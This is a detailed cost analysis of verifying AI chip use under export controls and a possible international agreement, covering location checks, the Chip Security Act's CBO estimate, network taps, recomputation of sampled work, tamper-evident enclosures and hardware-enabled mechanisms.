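Following up on failed checks could easily cost more than the servers. Suppose that each month one chip in a thousand stops responding or gives an unclear result, and that someone spends half an hour on each case. With 20 million chips, that is 240,000 cases a year, which would occupy about 70 people and cost $20 million. The real number might be lower, since one power cut can take every chip in a building offline and require only one investigation. Nobody knows the rate of false alarms, because nobody has run such a system at this scale.

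CSET is less optimistic about the price, calling the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial", but it still favors them over inspections. Feldgoise told Tavenner that his team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than location checks did. The team modeled smuggling across borders, so the result may not hold for a government hiding chips at home. CSET would also keep inspections to investigate leads from location checks.

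### What chipmakers have built since

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that customers can choose to install on their own chips. It is now generally available. According to Nvidia, the software keeps an inventory of a customer's chips and can confirm cryptographically that Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips are genuine. It also inventories chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but does not check that they are genuine.

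This is most of the chip-side software that a location check needs. But Fleet Intelligence sends its data to a service that Nvidia runs, and a customer with something to hide can choose not to install it. A verifier would need its own landmarks and a rule requiring every chip to respond.

Nvidia seems to think a chip-tracking rule is technically workable. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's staff had told him they could build the tracking his bill requires. The staff never put this in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips. If so, that older generation of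 chips may need only new software.

### The CBO estimate for the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use some method of detecting diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March. That version gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and accepts periodic audits as one of several methods.

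The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the bill's cost to the government in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, published on May 1, 2026. CBO expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $2.4 million a year and $12 million over 2026–2031. These employees would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters, and report to Congress. The estimate includes nothing for running landmark servers or visiting data centers, because the bill leaves that work to exporters.

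It also leaves out what exporters would pay. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires CBO to say whether a bill would impose large costs on private companies. But exporters already need a license to sell these chips abroad and have no right to one, so CBO doesn't count new license conditions as mandates, however much they cost.

CBO considers only one private cost. Companies that make, sell or transfer the chips without needing a license would have to give BIS information on request. CBO expects this to cost them less than $214 million a year, which is the law's threshold for 2026 and not an estimate. The actual cost could be far lower, since CBO thinks the companies already have the information.

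If exporters met the requirement with the audits that Aarne and Grunewald priced, they would pay $2.5 million a year for every million chips, about what the government would spend on the ten employees. With several million chips abroad, most of the total spending would be by exporters, which CBO's estimate doesn't include.

As of December 5, 2026, the bill had not become law but was close. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). A July article reposted by Senator Banks' office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), listed it among three chip bills that senators planned to attach to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip measures for the defense bill on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His endorsement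 was the last approval that three export bills needed, and the text could appear within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The final version may differ from the one that CBO examined.

### What an international agreement would add

IAPS and CBO both estimate low costs because they assume the chipmaker will cooperate. The US government can tell Nvidia to add software to its chips before exporting them, and can refuse an export license if Nvidia won't. Both estimates also cover only new chips under export controls, and an international agreement would have to cover more than those.

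#### Chips already sold

Perhaps 20 million chips would already be in use when an agreement began. Operators could upload most of the serial numbers from their inventories, but older chips may not be able to prove their identity remotely. If someone had to examine 1% of the chips in person, at ten minutes each, the work would take 33,000 hours and cost about $6 million, plus travel. Inspectors could do some of it on their first visits.

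Smuggled chips are a harder problem because their owners may not declare them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The median estimate of the number of physical chips is 466,000, enough for more than 90 clusters of 5,000 chips each.

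The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Public allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes they cover between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000. The two figures both build on the CNAS estimate for 2024, so they are not independent.

Some owners might declare these chips if China joined an agreement. Epoch AI notes that selling them is legal within China, so owners might have little to fear from the Chinese government. But a declaration could help American prosecutors find the supplier, which would give owners a reason to stay silent unless the agreement included an amnesty.

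#### Chips from outside the US supply chain

The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* excludes chips that China makes for itself, but an agreement between the United States and China would have to cover them. Huawei and other Chinese designers would have to add signing keys and software to their own chips, and the verifier would have to test several different designs. Nobody has estimated what this would cost.

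#### Shared control of the signing keys

Whoever issues the keys can also cheat with them. If a government could make a chipmaker issue two copies of the same key, a decoy at the declared site could answer while the real chip worked elsewhere. The government could also have the chipmaker make chips without keys and leave them out of the registry.

For export controls, the US government only has to trust Nvidia. Under an agreement, China would have to trust Nvidia's keys and the US would have to trust Huawei's. Each side could send staff to watch the other's chipmakers create the keys, and both could sign each chip's certificate. The equipment would probably be cheap compared with the staff and the negotiations.

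The landmarks raise the same problem. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's apparent location by about 700 kilometers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, which China would presumably reject. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about verification functions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. The two sides could each run a network of 1,900 landmarks and compare results, which would cost $8–25 million a year.

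#### Monitoring the factories

A registry is complete only if every new chip enters it, so the verifier would have to count chips where companies make and package them. Checking the customer's name on the order isn't enough, because a buyer can order through a front company. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei got more than 2 million chips from TSMC this way.

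Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, since each works around 1,760 hours a year and a year has 8,760 hours. At $300,000 per person, one post costs $1.5 million a year. Twenty posts would cost $30 million, more than 12 times CBO's annual figure for the whole Chip Security Act. The number of posts an agreement would need depends on the number of factories and on whether cameras could replace some inspectors.

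### The budget of an agency that already tracks chips

BIS is the existing agency that comes closest to doing this work. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for it for fiscal year 2027. They doubt that this would be enough even if Congress granted all of it, because BIS still relies on outdated technology.

The ten employees in CBO's estimate would cost about 0.5% of the $450 million. But that money also covers licensing and enforcement for every other product that BIS controls, so most of it isn't for AI chips.

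BIS also doesn't track each chip. Feldgoise told Tavenner that it finds diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from companies, voluntary disclosures and its checks abroad. An international verifier would have fewer products to oversee but would have to build the registry, the landmark network and the factory posts from nothing. It would also lack one of BIS's main advantages, which is that American chipmakers have to obey US law.

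## Network taps in existing data centers

A registry and location checks can show where a chip is, but not what it is computing. To learn that, the verifier could use network taps to monitor the data going into and out of the chips. Operators could add taps to existing data centers without replacing any AI chips. Baker and colleagues list taps as one of six layers of verification, each of which could eventually be enough to check compliance on its own. But they say someone still has to find suitable taps or design and manufacture them.

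### Two kinds of traffic

Network engineers call traffic between a data center and the outside world "north-south". In an AI data center, it includes users' questions, the model's answers and commands from staff who work remotely. "East-west" traffic stays inside the data center. It includes the intermediate results that AI chips constantly exchange when they train or run a model together, and the models and data they load from storage. One Cisco server design with eight Nvidia H200 chips has two network cards for north-south traffic and eight for east-west.

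The volumes differ far more than one would expect from the number of cards. The main source on this, and on what taps would cost, is *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by Naci Cankaya last updated in April 2026. Cankaya, who now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to find out whether taps could work in existing data centers at a modest cost. His unit of analysis is a group of 256 Nvidia Hopper chips in 32 servers, a standard commercial product.

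For north-south traffic, he starts from speeds that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published for its servers. At those speeds, one group could produce about 385,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. Each token goes to the user with its own labels, about 250 bytes in all. The total is 96 megabytes (0.77 gigabits) a second, which a cheap network card could monitor.

The same group has 256 links to other groups, and each can carry 400 gigabits a second in both directions. Their total capacity is 204,800 gigabits a second, about 270,000 times the north-south figure. Recording at that rate would use 26 terabytes of storage every second. The links aren't always full, but the gap is so large that recording everything is practical only at the edge of the data center.

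### What a tap records

A tap at the edge computes a hash, a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint of the data, so it doesn't have to store the data or send it to the verifier. *Network Traffic Hashing*, a set of lab notes from the hardware engineering company Amodo Design, explains the properties that make this work. The same data always gives the same hash, nobody can work backward from the hash to the data, and it is practically impossible to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

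The operator keeps the original data, and both sides keep the hashes. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes that the operator load this data into a small, isolated computing cluster on its own site. The cluster hashes the data again. If the new hashes match the stored ones, the data is the original, and the cluster can check whether the declared work explains it. The verifier learns the outcome without seeing the data.

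The operator also needs to know that the tap sends out only hashes. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) solve this by splitting the light in the outgoing fiber, so that the operator gets a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The operator can then recompute the hashes on its own machines, and neither side has to trust a chip that the other made.

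Hashes work less well for traffic inside the data center. Storing all the originals would take too much space, and rerunning the work often gives slightly different numbers. Because changing a single bit changes the hash, even an honest operator might fail the check. Cankaya therefore suggests that taps on the links between chips store small samples of the data itself.

### The edge estimate

Cankaya estimates the cost of edge taps for Colossus 1, which the AI company xAI built with about 200,000 Nvidia chips. Those chips make up about 780 groups, which at full use would together send users roughly 600 gigabits of text a second. Cankaya multiplies that figure by 100 to allow for other traffic.

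| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Links to tap | 60,000 gigabits ÷ 400 gigabits | 150 |
| Transceivers, two per link | 300 × $450 | $135,000 |
| Programmable chips, one per link | 150 × $5,000 | $750,000 |
| Total | $135,000 + $750,000 | $885,000 |
| Share of the cost of Colossus 1 | $885,000 ÷ $9.3 billion | About 0.01% |

A transceiver converts light into electrical signals and back. Each tap needs one to receive the data and one to send it on. The programmable chips, called field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), read the data and compute the hashes. Cankaya calculates that a 400-gigabit link would use less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA that sells for about $4,000, so his $5,000 estimate is conservative.

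The $9.3 billion is Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site, including land and utilities. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware alone at $7 billion. The taps would still cost only 0.013% of that.

Without the multiplication by 100, two taps would be enough, at a cost of about $12,000. Almost all of the $885,000 is therefore a safety margin, and it's hard to know how much of it an operator would need. Cankaya had no data on what real AI data centers send and receive, and he lists this as an open question. In his tests, a fast image generator produced about 300 times as much data per chip-hour as a language model. But the labels around each token already inflate text traffic about 60 times, which makes up most of the difference.

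The operator's storage could cost more than the taps. At 600 gigabits a second, Colossus 1 would send out 6.5 petabytes a day, or 2.4 million terabytes a year. If disk space costs $20 a terabyte, storing one year of originals would cost $47 million, more than 50 times the price of the taps. Compression would reduce this a lot, because the labels are nearly identical from one token to the next. Cankaya and Kryś expect storage to be a negligible share of a data center's cost. But if the real traffic were 100 times larger, storing a year of uncompressed originals would cost $4.7 billion, and the agreement would have to let operators delete data sooner. Storing one week of that traffic would cost about $90 million.

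### Sampling the traffic between chips

For the links between groups, Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every fiber. A splitter is a piece of fused glass that diverts 5% or 10% of the light into a second fiber. It uses no power and doesn't delay the data. The second fibers from all 256 links lead to an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen fiber at a time to an FPGA.

Cankaya suggests recording about 0.01% of the traffic, or 20 gigabits a second per group. Even this small sample is useful because the chips exchange large arrays of numbers that are practically unique to one computation. The verifier can compare a captured array with the work the operator declared, and the operator can't predict which arrays the tap will capture. Cankaya also suggests that the operator label each transfer with its job, so that the verifier doesn't have to search through an entire rerun of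 the job to find one array.

Cankaya estimates that the optical switch costs $10,000–15,000, extrapolating from a retail price of about $5,000 for a model with a quarter as many ports. The FPGA adds $5,000. Including smaller parts, he rounds the total up to $25,000 per group. At $9.3 billion for 200,000 chips, a group of 256 costs about $12 million, so the taps would add 0.2% to that cost.

#### Taps deeper in the network

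Taps between groups miss traffic between chips in the same group. To capture it, the operator would also have to tap links inside the group, many of which use multimode fiber. Multimode fiber has a wide core and works with cheap lasers, but its signal is usually too weak to share with a tap. The operator would have to replace the fiber and its transceivers with single-mode versions.

Cankaya says that deeper taps could cost up to 1.5% of the data center's cost. He doesn't show the calculation, but his prices lead to the same figure. Replacing the transceivers on 256 links with twin units at $585 each costs about $150,000. Adding the $25,000 for sampling brings the total to $175,000, or about 1.5% of the data center's $12 million cost.

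That figure assumes a twin unit at $585, or about $290 per transceiver, while the edge estimate uses $450. At the higher price, the 512 transceivers would cost $230,000, and the total would rise to 2.1%. If the operator orders single-mode parts when it builds the data center, Cankaya puts the extra cost at about 0.1%, and he says the industry is moving to single-mode fiber anyway.

### Two figures for the storage network

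Traffic on the storage network shows which models and datasets the chips load and when they save their progress. It comes in short bursts, so several groups can share the same taps. Cankaya estimates that a group's storage links can carry about 25,600 gigabits a second but are about 6% full on average. He prices taps for twice that average, or 3,000 gigabits a second, and has them hash all the traffic.

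The main text of his note gives the cost as 0.3–0.5% of the data center, while the appendix gives 0.6–0.75%. The prices in the appendix explain the gap:

| Item, per group of 256 chips | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 FPGAs at $5,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 64 optical receivers | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total without new optical parts | $35,000 (0.3%) | $50,000 (0.4%) |
| Replacing transceivers on 64 links | $40,000 | $40,000 |
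| Total with new optical parts | $75,000 (0.6%) | $90,000 (0.75%) |

If the operator uses ordinary transceivers as receivers, the cost of the receivers rises from $20,000 to $30,000, and the high total without new optical parts rises to $60,000, or 0.5%. The main text's range therefore fits a storage network that already has single-mode fiber, and the appendix's range fits one that needs new optical parts.

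The appendix is worded the opposite way, probably by mistake. Under its wording, 0.6–0.75% applies when the network already has suitable fiber and the $40,000 is extra, so a full retrofit would cost about 1%. But the listed parts don't add up to 0.6% without the $40,000.

This table applies all of the estimates to Colossus 1, treating it as 780 identical groups.

| Where the taps are | Cost per chip | Cost for Colossus 1 | Share of the data center's cost |
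|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | $4 | $0.9 million | 0.01% |
| Storage network | $140–230 | $27–47 million | 0.3–0.5% |
| Storage network, with new optical parts | $290–350 | $59–70 million | 0.6–0.75% |
| Between groups, sampled | $100 | $20 million | 0.2% |
| Inside groups, sampled, with new optical parts | $680 | $137 million | 1.5% |

An operator that installed edge taps, storage taps and sampling between groups would face a capital cost of 0.5–0.7% if its fiber was already suitable. The capital cost would be about 2.2% with deeper taps and new optical parts at both levels.

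### What the percentages leave out

Cankaya's figures cover only parts. They also exclude the isolated cluster that would analyze the records and the physical security that would stop anyone from running a cable around the taps.

Development is probably the smallest of the omitted costs. Cankaya and Kryś expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of the edge tap in a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time. Five engineers working for six months would cost $750,000 at $300,000 a year each. A version that rival governments would accept would need far more testing, including by experts who try to break it, but many data centers could share that cost.

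Installing the taps could cost almost as much as the parts. Colossus 1 has about 200,000 links between groups, and someone would have to splice a splitter into each one. At half an hour per link and $170 an hour, the work would cost $17 million. The half hour is a guess, and Cankaya lists secure installation as an unsolved problem. Tapping every cable would take much more work. A cluster of 100,000 chips has more than 600,000 optical cables, according to a slide deck on AI networks by Doddapaneni (2025).

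Downtime could cost more than either the parts or the labor. Cankaya estimates that a group serving users earns about $100,000 a day, although his traffic figures imply closer to $67,000. At either rate, one day offline to fit the taps would cost the operator more than twice the $25,000 spent on parts. Operators could avoid some of this loss by fitting taps during planned maintenance or before a new data center opens.

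The taps might also make the network less reliable. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta showing that some optical links already run on weak signals. He expects that diverting even 10% of the light would cause measurably more failures, and a brief failure on one link can interrupt a training job that uses thousands of chips. If an operator lost 0.1% of its computing time this way, the lost time over several years would be worth about half as much as the sampling taps cost. Nobody has measured the real effect. At the edge, a broken tap could cut off the whole data center, so operators would want spares, though even a complete second set would cost less than $1 million.

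#### The supply of parts

Prices might rise if many countries ordered taps at the same time. The scarcest part is the optical switch. Cankaya cites industry figures showing that about 10,000 switches were made in 2023, and a forecast of more than 50,000 a year by 2029. If the world has 20 million AI chips, sampling between groups would take about 78,000 switches.

Cankaya made a similar calculation for a worldwide rollout, but his totals don't match his stated assumption. He assumes 15 million H100-equivalents, or 58,600 groups, but lists 390,600 switches, which is enough for 100 million H100-equivalents. He may have used the stock he expected for 2027 instead.

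He suggests installing edge taps first, adding storage taps over some months or a year, and phasing in sampling of chip-to-chip traffic over several years. Parts supply would hardly limit the first step. At $4 a chip, edge taps for 20 million chips would cost about $90 million.

### Racks with copper wiring

A splitter works only on optical fiber. Over distances of a few meters, data centers often use copper cables, which are cheaper. No passive device can divert part of an electrical signal at these speeds, so a tap on copper would have to read the signal electronically and send it on.

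Cankaya describes two ways to add these taps. The maker of the switch chips could add an output that copies some of the traffic, or the operator could put signal-boosting chips called retimers into the cables, if their manufacturer adds a similar output. Each retimer would delay the data by about 60 nanoseconds or more, which matters for chips that work this closely together. Both options need a manufacturer's help and at least a year of preparation. Cankaya expects them to be costly but gives no price.

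The 0.2% estimate becomes weaker over time because more of the work now happens inside racks with copper wiring. In Cankaya's reference group, copper connects chips only within a server of eight. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips that way, and a planned system, the NVL576, would connect many more. Cankaya thinks a single NVL576 rack could train what counted as a frontier model in early 2026. Taps between racks would cost about the same but would miss most of the traffic from such a job. Google's chips pose a similar problem because more than 9,000 of them can work together in one pod, over optical links that are especially hard to split.

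Colossus 1 already contains some of these racks. OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2* quotes an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis that counts about 30,000 newer Nvidia chips there in NVL72 racks, alongside the 200,000 in ordinary servers. So about 13% of the chips at Cankaya's reference site don't fit his estimate.

Copper may not always link the chips inside racks. Marvell's *Why scale up AI networks demand scalable optical test* argues that copper is reaching its limits as groups of linked chips grow, although Marvell sells optical components and has an interest in the change. One alternative is to build the optical parts into the same package as the chip. *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that such products became ready for use only in 2025 and that separate transceivers are still the default. If optics replace copper inside racks, splitters might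 work there, but they would need new cost estimates for that hardware.

Cankaya proposes relying more on edge and storage taps, which still work when the racks use copper, because instructions have to enter the data center and results have to leave it however the chips inside are wired. These are also the cheapest taps in his estimate.

### Tests by Amodo and Lucid

Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. Deutsche Börse, for example, has 60 devices in Frankfurt that copy and timestamp trading data. AI data centers would need taps that also hash the data and that rival states could accept. Companies have only recently started to test such taps.

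Amodo tried to hash a 400-gigabit link with commercially available equipment. A server with a 32-core processor kept up with packets of ordinary size or larger, but not with very small ones. Nvidia's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, is more compact, but its hashing hardware reached only about 162 gigabits a second. Amodo concluded that a server on every link probably wouldn't be acceptable for schemes that have to hash more than 10,000 links, and that some schemes will need FPGAs or custom chips.

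This result matters little for the cost of edge taps. Even if each of the 150 links at Colossus 1 needed a $20,000 server, the servers would cost $3 million, or 0.03% of the data center's cost. The result matters more for the storage network, where Cankaya's estimate depends on three to six FPGAs handling a whole group. Cankaya worked out the FPGAs' speed from published chip designs, and Amodo has not yet built its FPGA version.

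Amodo is also building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026). Amodo has not published results from the pilot or a price for the taps.

Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing monitoring equipment at a government-funded research institute. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the 18-month project, which uses two servers with eight H100 chips each. Lucid installs the equipment, and the institute attacks it without showing Lucid the plan beforehand. Both have agreed to publish the results even if the equipment fails.

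Lucid's equipment summarizes network activity without copying the full traffic, so the project won't directly test Cankaya's design. It could still show how much work it takes to install such devices in a working data center and keep them secure. Lucid hasn't published any costs yet. It says scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices and making sure each one is installed correctly.

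## Recomputation, tamper protection and changes to chips

Logs and network taps only record evidence. To check it, the verifier needs computers that can rerun some of the declared work, in a place where neither side can falsify the results or steal the data. The verifier also needs equipment that reveals tampering. The chips, or a device beside them, could instead do some of the checking, but that could mean replacing some chips early.

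### Rerunning a sample of the work

In recomputation, a second computer gets the same model, data and instructions as the first, and the verifier checks that it produces the recorded result. Both computers do the same arithmetic, so rerunning 1% of the work takes about 1% of the original computing time. The full cost is:

extra compute = f × k × s

Here f is the fraction of the work that the verifier reruns, k is the number of separate clusters that rerun each sample, and s is how many times more compute a rerun takes than the original.

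Cankaya proposes at least three clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier, and one by a third party. All the clusters receive the same inputs, and no result leaves the building unless their outputs match.

If the clusters use the same kind of chip as the operator, s is close to 1. But the verifier may not trust chips that the other side designed, and simulating them on different hardware is slow. An expert told Baker and colleagues that simulation costs about 10,000 times as much as running the real chip. Cankaya proposes letting untrusted AI chips do the arithmetic while a small trusted computer compares the results. The AI chips never receive the answer that the operator recorded, so they can't fake a match.

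Small differences between runs come from rounding, because the result depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. For an exact match, the operator has to record the type of chip, the software version, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. According to Cankaya, only the last of these changes while a model is answering users, so the log can be short.

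#### How small the sample can be

The number of checks hardly depends on the total amount of work, as with decoy servers, so the sample can be a tiny fraction of that work. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day, or roughly one second of chip time per request. The table adds the cost of rerunning a sample on three clusters, assuming s is 1.

| Requests checked per day | False share ruled out if all pass (95% confidence) | The same share in chips | Chip time to rerun on three clusters | Chips needed for cryptographic proofs |
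|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 5,900 | 5 minutes | 1 |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | 600 | 50 minutes | 9 |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 60 | 8 hours | 93 |

The 200,000 chips provide 4.8 million chip-hours a day, so eight chip-hours is a negligible share. Even if simulating the operator's chips took the clusters 10,000 times as much compute, checking 1,000 requests a day would need only about 120 chips in each cluster.

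The last column covers zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a model produced a given output without revealing the model or the private data. They would remove the need for a secure cluster, because the verifier's machines would never handle the operator's data. But they take far more computing. Cankaya's figures come from zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, about 800 times the chip time of the request itself.

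For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take ten times as much compute, based on how zkLLM's compute use grew with model size. Making 10,000 proofs a day would then occupy about 930 chips, or 0.5% of the total. Rerunning the same requests on three clusters would occupy about 35 chips. The estimate for proofs extrapolates far beyond the models on which zkLLM was tested. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet reproduced an AI chip's exact rounding inside a proof.

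#### Training runs need larger samples

Training is more expensive to check because each sample is bigger. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips for 100 days, and the operator saves the model's state 10,000 times, or about every 14 minutes. The verifier can pick an interval between two saved states and rerun it. Checking 300 intervals gives a 95% chance of catching false records if they make up 1% of the run.

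Those 300 intervals make up 3% of the run, so rerunning each one on three clusters would take 9% of the run's compute. To keep up with the training, the clusters would need 9,000 chips in total, which would cost $450 million at $50,000 each. The same chips could check other runs afterward.

Saving the model ten times as often would reduce this to 900 chips and $45 million, but the operator would have to save a very large file every 86 seconds. The verifier could also accept a less sensitive test. In this run, 5% of the work equals the output of 5,000 chips, the cluster size that worries Scher and Thiergart. Detecting false records on that scale takes only 59 samples, so with 14-minute intervals the clusters would need about 1,800 chips.

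#### What random samples miss

An operator could join parts of two different training runs and declare them as one. Baker and colleagues point out that the records would be wrong only at the join, which a random sample would probably miss. They suggest also checking every interval with tests that need less compute. An operator could also declare the same job twice and use the extra hours for secret work, so the verifier would have to look for duplicates.

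Recomputation can't reveal work that the operator never declared. To find it, the verifier could compare the declared work with the chips' power use. Baker and colleagues say that precise accounting may require a sensor on every chip, while one per rack would be less accurate. With 20 million chips, every $100 in the price of a sensor adds $2 billion to the total if each chip has one, or $28 million if each 72-chip rack has one.

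### What a secure cluster adds

A secure cluster has to protect both the verifier and the operator. In one arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and runs the computers, while the operator controls an outer room around them. The operator checks that nobody carries data out, and may have to enclose the room in metal to block radio signals.

Cankaya suggests that the clusters could be as small as three server racks in each data center. A rack holds 32 chips if it has four ordinary servers, or 72 if it is an NVL72. At $50,000 per chip, the chips alone for three racks would cost about $5–11 million. A cluster of this size could check answers given to users but not large training runs.

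| Data centers with their own secure clusters | Capital cost of the chips |
|---|---|
| 99 | $0.5–1.1 billion |
| 470 | $2.3–5.1 billion |
| 1,900 | $9–21 billion |

So when the verifier is checking answers to users, the cost depends more on the building and its equipment than on the sampling rate. Three racks would add about 0.1% to the cost of Colossus 1. The same racks would add 1–2% at a site with 10,000 chips, even though they would be idle most of the time.

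Small sites could share sets of clusters, and fifty shared sets would cost $240–540 million. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a single data center that all parties have verified, along with simple monitoring hardware in the data centers being checked. They think both could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Sharing, though, requires sending sensitive data off the operator's site. Cankaya's design avoids this but leaves more secure rooms to protect.

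### Enclosures, seals, cameras and sensors

Taps are useless if the operator can send data around them. A hidden device could transmit by radio, through the power cables, or through vibrations in the cooling water. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes putting groups of racks in sheet-metal enclosures, filtering the power lines, installing sensors to detect hidden signals, and adding noise to drown them out.

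The paper estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster. That is at most $120,000, or about $470 per chip, for a $12 million group of 256 chips. The maximum would be $93 million for Colossus 1 and about $9 billion for 20 million chips. The estimate comes from a three-week study and excludes installation, guards and inspections. The power filters may be the hardest part to buy in quantity, because manufacturers make the most secure ones in small numbers and largely by hand.

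The enclosures can be cheap because they don't have to stop every leak. MIRI calculates that copying a model with 70 billion parameters over a hidden link of 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years. The secure clusters need better protection because the verifier's machines process the operator's secrets there. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from these clusters could matter.

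#### Seals and sealed boxes

Seals and cameras are simpler. Data centers already have cameras, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that adapting existing seals and similar methods to AI chips would take 2–10 person-years. At $300,000 per person-year, that would cost $0.6–3 million, which every data center could share. Some older seals used in arms control have reportedly failed, so part of the work would be trying to break the new ones.

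The main cost of a sealed box may be repairs. A box around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but someone has to open it whenever a part fails. The alternative is to install spare chips and never open it. If 0.45% of chips fail each year, as at the US supercomputing center, four spares would be enough for about 97% of 72-chip racks over five years. They would cost $200,000 per rack, or 5.6% of the price of its chips. But if 5% fail each year, as CNAS expected, about 18 of the 72 would fail in five years, and permanent sealing would make little sense. These estimates don't include failures of cables, fans and other parts.

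Some proposals go further and have the box destroy the chip if someone breaks in, for instance with a surge of electricity. This would stop an operator from openly abandoning the agreement and using the chips anyway, but false alarms would be expensive. If the boxes destroyed one chip in a thousand by mistake each year, the annual loss would be 20,000 chips, or $1 billion.

It is also unclear how well such boxes would work. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found only four products with the highest US certification for this kind of protection. Those products protect small security processors, but an AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape from the box. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

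### Three ways to build checks into the hardware

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or beside a chip that reports or restricts how the chip is used. The verifier could use features that chips already have, add a secure processor next to each chip, or wait for new chips with the checks built in.

| | Existing features | Added secure processor | New chip design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Shortest, since it needs only software or firmware | 2–4 years if it fits easily | 3.7–7.9 years until the new chips displace the old |
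| Cost per chip | Little for software, but $30,000–50,000 if the chip needs replacing | $500–1,000 if it adds 1–2% to the chip's price | Design cost shared by millions of chips |
| Lost performance | About 3% if the chip encrypts its links to other chips | Less, but the added hardware uses power and space | Probably lowest, with dedicated circuits |
| Do old chips need replacing? | Yes, if they aren't secure enough | No | Yes, or the verifier has to wait |

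#### Features already on chips

Many chips can already sign a record of the software and data they load. The operator could give these records to the verifier, or have a trusted program check them. A firmware update might also make chips stop working unless they regularly receive a new license, which the verifier could withhold if evidence is missing.

These features weren't designed to resist a government that owns the chips. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Software updates can fix some flaws, but not those in the hardware. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's version worked only within a single server as of April 2025, which made it unsuitable for large training runs. They consider such features more useful for domestic regulation, or as a temporary measure while better hardware is in development.

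Petrie and Aarne estimate that an H100 would need about 0.5% of its computing capacity to encrypt data going to the wider network, 3% for data on its fast links to nearby chips, and 11% for all traffic to its own memory. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the capacity needed.

#### A secure processor beside each chip

The proposals for an added processor are called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The processor monitors what the AI chip does, checks it against the agreed rules, and signs a certificate that reveals only the result. A secure enclosure protects the processor from tampering. The parties can update the rules later if enough of them approve.

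Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the processor on the network card, because data has to pass through the card to reach other servers. Operators can also replace the card without changing the AI chip. The processor would check the arithmetic by repeating a small random part of it. They suggest making the processor powerful enough to keep up with one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's capacity.

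Development would cost an estimated $10–100 million. The separate estimates for the enclosure, processor, activity log and automated checks add up to roughly 42–92 person-years, or $13–28 million at $300,000 per person-year. A budget near $100 million would leave money for manufacturing and security tests. Even $100 million spread over 20 million chips is only $5 per chip, so the price of each device matters much more than the cost of development.

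The cost of the devices is still uncertain, but Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would tolerate a 1–2% increase in their costs in normal circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported the project.

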